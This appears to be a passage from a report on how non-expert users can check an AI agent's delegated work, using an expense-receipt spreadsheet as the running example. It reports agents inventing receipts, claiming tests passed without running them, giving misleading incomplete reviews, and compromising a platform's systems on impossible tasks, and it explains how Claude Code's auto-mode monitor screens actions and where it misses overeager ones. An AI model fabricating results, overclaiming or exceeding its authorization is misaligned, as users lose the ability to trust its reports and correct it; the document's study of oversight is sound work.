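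An impossible task used as a test should also be harmless. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* mentions a case in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. It is safer for the owner to run the test on a copy of the spreadsheet, with an agent that can read the mailbox but not change it.

### Asking about one item

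After the job, the owner can ask, "Which email contains the receipt for row 187?" and then open and read that email. The owner should find it in the mailbox rather than rely on the agent's quotation, which could also be made up. This check takes about a minute and catches both an invented receipt and a genuine one attached to the wrong line. It can't reveal something the agent left out, because there is no entry to ask about.

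When a source won't open, the agent may have invented it, or the page may have disappeared since the agent read it. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), in which two reviewers opened the source behind each of an agent's findings about ten scholars, notes the second possibility.

The owner can also ask about an unusual case in ordinary words: "We sent a chair back in March. What did you do with the refund?" If the agent recorded that refund as a purchase, it may have done the same with the others. The question takes a minute, but it tests only the rule for that kind of case, and the programmers who tested the gym billing code often failed to pick a case that could reveal the fault. Refunds, duplicate purchases, foreign currencies and the last day of the year are good cases to try first. The owner should then check the row itself, since the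 agent may describe the right rule without having followed it.

### How many rows to open

Opening all 200 receipts would settle the matter, but at half a minute each it would take an hour and 40 minutes. Opening a random sample is quicker.

If 20 of the 200 numbers are invented, a row picked at random has a 90% chance of being genuine. Checking 10 random rows therefore finds at least one invented number about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Checking 29 finds one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁹) and takes a quarter of an hour.

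This formula allows the same row to come up twice. An owner who never repeats a row does slightly better, as these exact figures show:

| Rows opened | Chance of finding at least one if 20 are invented | If 5 are invented | If 1 is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 23% | 5% |
| 29 | 96% | 55% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 77% | 25% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 50% |

If only one of the 200 entries is invented, the owner would have to open 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A clean sample can therefore show that invented entries aren't common, but not that there are none. After 29 clean entries, the owner can be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten is invented.

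This makes sampling a poor defense against rare but serious deviations, such as a single payment to the wrong account. The owner should instead check every item where a mistake would be expensive and sample the rest. If 12 of the 200 expenses are over $500, opening all 12 takes six minutes. The owner should also check every action that is hard to undo, such as a large invoice payment, since there may be only a few.

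The calculation also assumes that the owner picks the rows at random. Checking the first ten rows can miss errors that began later, and ten examples offered by the agent aren't a random sample. The owner must also recognize an invention on seeing it. If the owner dismisses half of the missing receipts as misfiled, the chance of catching an invention in ten rows falls from 65% to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

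Checking a sample of rows cannot reveal an expense that the agent left out of the spreadsheet. To find missing expenses, the owner has to pick receipts from the mailbox and look for them in the spreadsheet.

### Asking the agent to check itself

Asking "Are you sure?" is the easiest check, but the agent may not notice its own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models were significantly worse at correcting errors in their own output than errors that came from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average "blind-spot rate" of 64.5% across fourteen open-source models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced that rate by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could have corrected many of these errors but normally didn't. The models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

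A model may not find more errors in its own work when a user pastes that work into a new conversation. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The model that had written them found 28% of the errors when it reviewed them in the same conversation and 27% in a new one. Asking for a second review in the same conversation lowered the share to 23%.

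Asking the agent to reread the evidence probably helps more than telling it to "check your work", since rereading the records they had changed seemed to help the agents in *Experience Rot*. The owner could ask it to "open each receipt again and copy out the supplier's name and the total", then compare what it copies with the rows.

### Asking a second AI

Some people use one AI to check another. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), which analyzes Reddit posts about AI legal advice, quotes a user who made the models "argue with each other". In about 30 of the posts (19.6%), people asked other Reddit users to assess an AI's answer.

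A second AI does find some different errors. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the small difference could be chance, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than one from another developer. A cheaper second model did no better than self-review. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) similarly concludes that giving the job to the stronger model in the first place usually works as well as having a second model review and rewrite the answer.

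False alarms are a bigger problem for non-experts. Only about 29% of the faults that GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real faults that nobody had planted, but the user would have to work out which. The severity labels were little help, since the second models rated 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms as major or critical. Song's study was small, matched findings to errors automatically, and used only Korean texts, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

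### When two AIs make the same mistake

Agreement between two AIs is less reassuring than it looks, because they may share an error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives this result. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

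*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges, which here is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By the same formula, two such judges are worth about 1.7, and no number of them could be worth more than 4.8 (1 / 0.21).

Choosing good models doesn't solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. A weaker model might make more distinctive mistakes, but it would also miss more. A strong model from another developer is probably the best compromise.

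*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposes some shared errors without using the right answer, by presenting two AIs with a claim and its opposite. If both AIs accept both claims, they must share an error, since the claims can't both be true. The shop owner could similarly ask an AI to confirm that the van is fully deductible this year and then, in a new conversation, to confirm that it isn't. If the AI agrees both times, its agreement isn't evidence for either claim. If it accepts only one, it could still be wrong. The paper tested models, so it's unknown how well this works for ordinary users.

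### Advisers, debaters and evidence

In several recent experiments, non-experts judged factual claims with help from AI. The results suggest what kind of help to ask a second AI for, although the participants weren't checking an agent's finished work.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. In some sessions, two AIs argued opposite sides of a claim, while in others a single AI adviser argued one side, which was correct about half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison on little-known scientific topics as part of five experiments with 507 people.

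| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. When people had the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they abandoned it in about half of the sessions. An agent defending its own false report is in a similar position to that adviser.

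The improvement in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is less impressive than it looks, because they deliberately included many people who started with mistaken beliefs, and even after the debate, people were wrong more than four times in ten. Combining the votes of several people who had each read the debate raised accuracy further, from 43.1% to 62.5%, but letting them discuss it did not improve accuracy. A user with two or three willing friends might therefore do best to ask each of them separately.

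People can also side with the better talker in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments using jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or early framing. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had selected rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments might have less effect, and the experiment was too small to show which technique mattered most.

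In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to fact-check sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Unaided, people were right 69.3% of the time. A short debate didn't help, and neither did the AI's verdict with its reasoning, because people did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Only a list of search results and quotations, with no verdict, clearly raised accuracy, to 73.3%. The list seemed to help when the AI would have been right, without doing harm when it would have been wrong.

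*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why debate sometimes fails. In its tests with AI judges, a critic helped only if it had more knowledge than the judge and the judge checked its claims. The AI was right only about 60% of the time on the sentences Jain and colleagues used, less often than unaided people, so it had little knowledge to add.

Showing people likely answers carries a similar risk. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but did not clearly improve it on questions the AI had got wrong.

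Asking a second AI where to look for errors seems better than asking it whether the work is correct. For example, the owner could ask which ten rows look least like real purchases and which document would show whether each one is real. If the AI picks badly, the owner wastes five minutes, but a mistaken "everything looks fine" could lead the owner to stop checking.

When participants had more practice at fact-checking, the list of quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

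### When these checks aren't enough

All of these checks assume that the user can recognize a bad result when they see it, but the owner can't do this for the van. The end state is a figure on a tax form, and the source is a rule that the owner may misread. There is only one decision, so there is nothing to sample, and a second AI may have the same misunderstanding as the first.

The user needs an accountant here, though perhaps only for that one question. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong treatment, a mistake that would cost $2,000 and that the accountant would catch nine times out of ten. The check would then be worth up to $180 (0.1 × 0.9 × $2,000). The same reasoning applies to a contract, a medical decision or the security of a website that handles customers' data.

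When an expert costs too much, the user can try to keep the action reversible. The agent can draft an email without sending it, book a refundable fare, or work on a copy of a folder. This limits the damage only if the user notices the problem while they can still undo the action. A user can easily see a wrong date on a refundable ticket, but may not learn of a wrong tax treatment until an audit years later.

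A user who can't recognize a bad result, undo it or get an expert to look at it is better off not delegating that decision. The agent can still do the parts the user can check. It could gather the invoice, loan agreement and mileage records for the van, and the owner would only have to open the folder to see whether they were all there.

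## What an agent should report without being asked

People who have to find problems by asking questions will mostly find the ones they already suspect. A shop owner can ask which email contains the receipt for row 187, but not about an assumption they don't know the agent made. The agent's record of the job shows which searches found nothing, which folders it couldn't open and which cells it changed, so it could include these facts in the final report without being asked. The report can't include everything, though, or it would be as hard to use as a 600-step log.

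One way to choose is to start from what users fail to discover, and include whatever would have revealed it:

| What to report | Failure it exposes | Why the user might miss it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the request or plan | Deviation | Someone who approved a plan may assume that the agent followed it |
| Assumptions | A choice the user would have made differently | Two of 12 people noticed that an agent had assumed a family lived out of state |
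| Items not found, and any estimates used instead | Fabricated completion | Three of six people didn't notice that an agent had estimated a ticket price |
| Parts not done | Overclaiming | An unread file leaves no mark on a finished brief |
| Checks run and not run | Overclaiming | An agent reported "All tests pass" without running any |
| Actions outside the expected scope | Deviation | Users have no reason to look in places the task didn't involve |
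| Irreversible actions | Damage that the user finds too late | The user may not know there is a deadline for objecting |
| What to verify first | Any of these | Programmers missed planted defects mostly because their checks were too general |

An agent should report whether it looked for a missing item and found nothing or never looked, because both leave an empty cell but call for different responses. If the agent searched for a receipt and found nothing, the owner should write to the supplier, but if it never searched, the owner should tell it to finish the job. The agent should also report any estimate separately, because a filled cell gives the owner no hint that something is missing.

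A final report comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, so the agent should ask before taking one. It should still list the action afterward, since the user may have a few hours to cancel an order or stop a payment.

The agent's suggestion about what to check first is probably the most useful item for a non-expert, but also the easiest to get wrong. An agent may be able to identify the rows where it guessed, but it can't point to a mistake it hasn't noticed. The owner should check the suggested row and also one picked at random.

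### Two reports on the same job

Here is a poor report on the 200 receipts:

> I matched all 200 expenses to receipts from your mailbox and photo folder and double-checked everything. Your spreadsheet is ready for the accountant!

A better agent would have left the 20 gaps open and reported them:

> I found receipts for only 180 of the 200 lines, so the spreadsheet isn't ready for your accountant. My first question is whether Marlow Paper and MP Trading are the same supplier. I assumed so on 11 lines, including row 62. I wrote MISSING on the 20 lines without receipts, which total $1,640. The largest is row 187, for $310. Some of those receipts may be in the mailbox's archive folder, which I couldn't open. On 4 lines, the photo is too blurred to read the receipt number, so I entered the purchase date instead of the number you asked for. I compared the total on each receipt with the amount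 in its row, but I didn't check whether any receipt appears on two lines. I filled in the receipt column and changed nothing else in the spreadsheet. I didn't send, move or delete any emails. You can undo my edits in the version history.

The better report starts with how much of the job the agent finished and what that means for the owner, so an owner who reads only the first two sentences won't file the tax return. The poor report encourages them to file it. Its word "matched" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the agent opened 200 receipts or that it filled 200 cells.

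The question about Marlow Paper comes next because the owner can probably answer it from memory, without any skill with spreadsheets or tax. The answer settles 11 lines at once. An agent writing the poor report could have made the same assumption without mentioning it.

The $1,640 figure helps the owner decide how much effort to put into finding the missing receipts, and the largest one is an obvious place to start. Without the line about the archive folder, the owner might spend an afternoon writing to suppliers for receipts that are already in the mailbox.

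The blurred photos are a small departure from the request, and the owner may not mind. But the accountant might, and if the report didn't mention them, the owner would have no chance to ask.

"I compared the total on each receipt with the amount in its row" is more useful than "double-checked", which could describe almost anything, because the owner can tell which mistakes the check could have caught. In the next sentence, the agent mentions the shortcut of using one supermarket receipt for several lines, which this check couldn't have caught. The owner can now check for duplicates or ask the agent to do so.

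The last line covers places where the owner wouldn't normally look. Someone who gave an agent access to their mailbox to find receipts has little reason to check whether it also deleted anything.

An agent could make up a report like this too. Its specific claims would be easier to disprove than "all 200 matched", but the owner would still need evidence from outside the report to know they are true.

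### "Nothing skipped" is different from silence

Even if the agent had searched everywhere, its report should include the "not done" line and state that it skipped nothing. Without that line, the owner couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped nothing or hadn't kept track.

Suppose an agent leaves part of the work undone in 30 of 100 jobs and admits it in 20 of them. If it mentions skipped work only when it has some to admit, the owner gets 80 reports that mention none and can't tell from them which 10 jobs are incomplete. If every report has to include a line on skipped work, the line will be visibly missing when the agent forgets to consider the question.

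Hospitals have a similar problem when one doctor hands patients over to the next. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a structured handover called I-PASS. Nurses assessing the written handovers counted a to-do list as included if it contained tasks or said there was "nothing to do", and contingency plans as included if the doctor had written what to do in case of trouble or that they expected none. They counted a blank space as an omission in both cases.

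If AI agents are required to state what they skipped, they might admit some gaps they would otherwise have left unmentioned, but they might also falsely report "nothing skipped", which would be worse than not mentioning the gap. Zhu and colleagues found many more false claims of success when a request forced models to choose an answer.

Requiring the agent to report a count may be better than requiring a yes or no. "Receipts opened: 180 of 200" is no harder to write than "nothing skipped", and a program can compare it with the agent's record. The agent should also be allowed to write "I didn't keep count", so that it doesn't invent a number to complete the form.

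### What structured handovers achieved

I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The researchers introduced it on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors across 10,740 admissions, during the six months beforehand and the same calendar months afterward.

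| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The rate of unpreventable harm, which better handovers shouldn't affect, barely changed, so it is less likely that the hospitals had simply started treating healthier children. Handovers also became more complete, and doctors spent about as long on the spoken part, with 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after it.

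The format may explain only part of the improvement. The doctors also attended a two-hour workshop, practiced in role plays and got feedback from senior staff who observed them, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects. The study had no control hospitals. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether they were working in the period before or after the change, although the physicians who classified each incident didn't. At three of the nine hospitals, errors didn't clearly fall, even though handovers had improved there too. Medication errors, the largest category, didn't clearly fall either (12.0 per 100 admissions before and 11.1 after), so better communication evidently doesn't prevent every kind of mistake.

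I-PASS has two features that an agent's report could copy. It starts with how sick the patient is, so the incoming doctor knows where to focus, and it always uses the same headings, so a missing one is easy to notice. Software could enforce both features without a training workshop.

But the incoming doctor can judge whether a handover makes medical sense, while a non-expert often can't judge an agent's account of its work. The doctor can also question a colleague who knows the patient and shares responsibility for them. I-PASS is therefore good evidence that structure helps competent people pass on what they know, but much weaker evidence that it would help a shop owner catch a false report.

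### How much explanation helps

Research on people who work with military robots has tested the content of reports more directly. Much of it uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review by Australia's defense research agency, DST Group, describes the model's three levels. At Level 1, the agent gives its goal, current state and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds its reasons. Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

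The poor expense report contains only Level 1 information. The better one adds some Level 2 information, such as the reason for entering dates on four lines, and some Level 3 information, such as the possibility that missing receipts are in the archive.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level. At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. At the middle level, they also saw the agent's reasons, and at the highest, they saw its uncertainty as well, in statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will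 affect speed".

Wright, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), with 60 people aged 18 to 32 recruited through a Florida university. After about an hour and a half of training, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which they should have rejected. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours old the information was.

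| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, Mercado and colleagues | Wrong suggestions accepted, Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | About 45% | 54% |
| Suggestion and reason | 33% | 19% |
| One further detail | 19% (uncertainty) | 44% (age of the information) |

Giving a reason helped in both experiments. In the convoy experiment, this was probably because participants could compare the reason with their commander's messages, while a bare suggestion gave them little to compare.

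The extra detail helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. Stating what the agent doesn't know shows people where its plan might be weak. Giving the age of a fog report leaves them to work out whether six hours is too old, and Wright and colleagues concluded that this ambiguity encouraged complacency. The shop owner's report should likewise include details the owner can act on, such as "I couldn't open the archive folder", rather than ones like "I completed 612 steps in 41 minutes".

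These results don't settle how much an agent should explain. In a second convoy experiment, where participants also had information about the alternative route, the agent's reasons made little difference. DST Group reviewed five studies and found no consistent benefit from adding predictions or uncertainty to the reasons. People may also dislike information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) found that usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty, although operators' performance improved. A developer guided by satisfaction ratings could therefore remove useful information from the report.

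The participants in both experiments decided whether to accept a suggestion before anyone acted on it, whereas the owner reads about work the agent has already done. The participants also had reliable information. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's recommendations could be wrong, but its supporting information was always accurate. An agent that overclaims also gives inaccurate supporting information.

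Stowers and colleagues' display does offer a useful pattern for reporting assumptions. It first showed what the agent was uncertain about, which was how long a search would take, and then what the agent had assumed, which was that the searchers would find the man quickly. The line about Marlow Paper follows this pattern in two short sentences. From a vaguer statement, such as "some supplier names may vary", the owner would learn of the same problem but not what the agent had done about it.

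### What developers expect of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, distinguishes between misunderstanding a task and making mistakes while carrying it out. To reduce misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions where appropriate. To reduce the harm from mistakes, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

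An agent that asked about everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) expects an agent with incomplete instructions to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". That is reasonable, but every detail the agent fills in is an assumption the user hasn't seen. The more of these choices an agent is free to make, the more important it is for its final report to list the ones that affect the result.

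According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 18 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It helps the shop owner to know that an agent can't open some folders, but they also need to know that it came across a folder it couldn't open during this job.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) comes closer to addressing reporting. The professional standards it sets for Claude include being honest about what it did and didn't do, and about any mistakes it made. This covers several items in the table above, but it is a general principle, not a format that users could recognize.

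These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Anthropic acknowledges this in the constitution and promises to be open about "the ways in which Claude's behavior comes apart from our intentions". In OverclaimBench, most of the incomplete reviews by both companies' models were misleading. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July, before the August update, so the model's OverclaimBench result can't show whether the new section has made a difference.

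### When a fuller report backfires

The most obvious objection is that people won't read the better report, since it is about five times as long as the poor one and they delegated the receipts to avoid dealing with them. This is why the order matters so much. An owner who stops after the second paragraph knows that the job is unfinished and that they have a question to answer, and they can read the rest if they need it.

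Length becomes a bigger problem on larger jobs. An agent that plans a family's move abroad might make 60 assumptions, and a list of all 60 would hide the three that matter. The report could list only those that would affect the cost, the dates or what the family has to do, and link to the rest. But the agent then has to judge what matters to the family, and it may leave out an assumption they would have objected to.

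People may also stop noticing caveats. "AI can make mistakes" appears below every chatbot answer, so users can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is wrong. An agent can avoid this by leaving out any warning that would be equally true of every job. For example, it would report "on 4 lines, the photo is too blurred to read" rather than "some receipts may be inaccurate."

The line about skipped work is harder to defend because it should appear in every report. After reading "Skipped: nothing" twenty times, the owner will probably miss a change in the twenty-first report. The agent could help by putting all the empty headings in one short line at the end and any gap in the first sentence, as in the example, so that the owner doesn't have to notice a small change in a familiar list. Even so, after months of good news, the owner may not pay much attention to the first sentence.

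The design objection that worries me most is that an agent's candor can lead users to trust its work more than they should. A satisfaction survey could easily miss this.

An owner who reads an admission about four blurred photos may be more likely to believe the agent about the other 176 numbers. In the convoy experiment, people who got the extra detail rated their trust in the agent at 61.6 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 54.4 for those who got only the reason. But they also accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

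Plain wording reduces this effect. The agent can leave out apologies, enthusiasm and assurances such as "I was very careful", none of which the owner can check. It can also link each claim to something the owner can open, such as row 62. The owner should treat an admission as information only about the item it concerns. An agent that is honest about four photos may still have attached a genuine receipt to the wrong line without noticing.

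There is little direct evidence about non-experts to support any of these replies. The closest test, of a checklist with listed assumptions, involved only technology employees. A proper test would give shop owners finished spreadsheets with known faults, vary the order and length of the reports, and count how many owners found the faults. It would also need to run long enough to show whether owners still read a report's first sentence on the fiftieth job.

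## When an agent should interrupt the user

An agent that isn't sure what the user wants can stop and ask, notify the user and carry on, or leave the matter for the final report. The final report is soon enough to mention a blurred photo, but too late to mention an email to a supplier that the user would never have sent.

### What a question costs

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) offers a way to decide when to interrupt the user. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. If it was moderate, LookOut asked first, and if it was low, LookOut did nothing.

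Horvitz derived the two thresholds from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Acting is the best option if the user wants the appointment and usually the worst if they don't. Asking wastes a little time if they want it but avoids a mistake if they don't. The threshold for acting also depends on what the user is doing. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants the appointment before it acts.

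An agent can do more damage than opening a calendar, and how much depends on whether the user can undo it. Horvitz's reasoning extends to this case. Let *q* be the chance that the user would object, *c* the cost of interrupting them, and *n* the smaller cost of a notification. *L*₁ is the loss that remains if the user objects right away, and *L*₂ the loss that remains if they find out at the end. The expected costs are then:

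- **Stop and ask:** *c*
- **Notify and continue:** *n* + *q* × *L*₁
- **Final report:** *q* × *L*₂

The agent should choose the cheapest. Suppose a question costs the shop owner $2 (four minutes at $30 an hour) and a glance at a notification costs 25 cents. With some made-up odds and losses, each option wins once:

| Decision | *q* | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Ask | Notify | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
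| Enter a date where the photo is too blurred to read | 20% | $1 | $1 | $2 | $0.45 | **$0.20** |
| Treat Marlow Paper and MP Trading as one supplier | 10% | $1 | $10 | $2 | **$0.35** | $1 |
| Email 20 suppliers for copies of missing receipts | 30% | $40 | $40 | **$2** | $12.25 | $12 |

The owner can correct the dates at any time, so a notification about them can wait. A wrong assumption about Marlow Paper gets harder to correct as the agent builds on it, so it helps to notify the owner early. Nobody can unsend 20 emails, so a notification after they go out only lets the owner learn about the problem sooner.

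The $2 figure is right only if the owner reads the question. If the owner approves nine out of ten unwanted actions by reflex, asking about the emails costs $12.80 ($2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × $40), which is more than not asking.

### What 97% approval means

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to approval prompts after seeing too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) cites it as a reason for moving away from prompts, and reports that users accepted 93% of them. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

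An approval rate alone can't show whether users are careless. Suppose two people each see 1,000 prompts and reject 30. One sees 30 harmful requests and rejects them all. The other sees 100 harmful requests and rejects only 14 of them, along with 16 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the second person lets 86 harmful actions through.

Telling these two people apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the user catches them. It would also help to know how long people look at each prompt and how often they later undo something they approved.

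In a test published by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with growing fatigue. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

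The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing prompts. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to show that a high approval rate can hide a lot of inattention. It doesn't show that most approvals in ordinary use are mistakes. Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and people probably stop reading prompts after a long run of harmless ones.

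Even users who read prompts carefully can't judge some of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A shop owner can decide whether to approve "Permanently delete 14 emails from your archive" but not a prompt that shows only the name of a script.

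### How auto mode chooses

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. According to Anthropic, reading files needs no check, nor does editing files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a separate AI model that checks whether they are dangerous and whether the user authorized them.

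This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. This matters for the rule above because an agent that goes off task may be wrong about *q*. For example, if it finds no problem with emailing 20 suppliers, it will have no reason to ask the user first.

The model first makes a quick judgment that errs toward blocking, then reviews the actions it flagged more carefully. In tests on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, this review cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. But in a set of only 52 real overeager actions, it also raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. An instruction like "Sort out the missing receipts" could cause the same confusion,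 since it's unclear whether it covers writing to suppliers.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with auto mode.

Auto mode is designed to stop dangerous actions, so it wouldn't help with the invented receipts. The failed searches would be a better trigger for an interruption. If the agent finds no receipt for four of the first 20 lines, it could ask whether there is another folder to search, while the answer can still save work.

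### When most warnings are wrong

Suppose that 2% of an agent's actions are off task, and a warning system catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the on-task ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 20 are off task, and the system flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 on-task actions. Only 18 of the 67 warnings, or about 27%, are correct.

The false-alarm rate makes a big difference here. If 2% of actions were off task, auto mode's published error rates would give these results:

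| Per 1,000 actions | Off-task actions flagged (of 20) | Good actions flagged (of 980) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example system | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Auto mode, quick judgment only | 19 | 83 | 18% |
| Auto mode, both steps | 17 | 4 | 81% |

With the second look, the system misses about two more off-task actions but raises 79 fewer false alarms, which seems worthwhile if a person has to respond to each flag. However, this depends on how often the agent goes off task. As the agent improves, a smaller share of the same system's warnings are right, so users have less reason to believe them. If only 0.2% of actions were off task, just 3.5% of the example system's warnings would be right.

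Many false alarms can be acceptable when a missed off-task action is expensive. If each warning costs the user $2, the example system's 67 warnings cost $134. If each off-task action would cost $50, a user who stops all 18 saves $900. A user who catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, saves about $122, which is less than the warnings cost.

### Crying wolf

After too many false alarms, people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested separating two kinds of trust in a warning system: compliance, which means responding when it warns, and reliance, which means assuming all is well when it is silent. People can also trust warnings too much. The students in Meyer's study partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but kept responding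 to warnings that gave no useful information.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how an alarm's errors affect two kinds of trust, compliance and reliance. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no alarm, while others had one that was perfect, gave many false alarms or missed many failures. Each imperfect alarm was right on 48 of 80 trials.

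| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d*′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than students with no alarm. They took longer to respond even to genuine alarms, apparently because they double-checked the gauge. They also tracked the target less well while the alarm was silent, so false alarms had damaged their reliance as well as their compliance. Students whose alarm missed failures still trusted it when it sounded, and they did about as well on the gauge as students with no alarm.

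Each group had only about eight students. Still, 40 of the 72 alarms in the false-alarm group were genuine (56%), about twice the 27% in the example.

Later work suggests a rough limit of about 75% reliability, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports, citing Wickens and Dixon (2007) among others. Below that, people may keep depending on an aid even when they would do better to ignore it. This limit doesn't transfer directly to warnings about agents. The example system is right about 949 of 1,000 actions, well above 75%, because nearly all the actions are good and it mostly stays silent. A developer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, even though nearly three in four of its warnings are false.

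Dixon and colleagues also told the students which kind of error to expect, and a red or green flash after every trial showed whether they had responded correctly. So the students with the miss-prone alarm knew to watch the gauge. A shop owner gets no such feedback when an agent does something wrong without a warning, so the owner may keep taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Too many questions and too few

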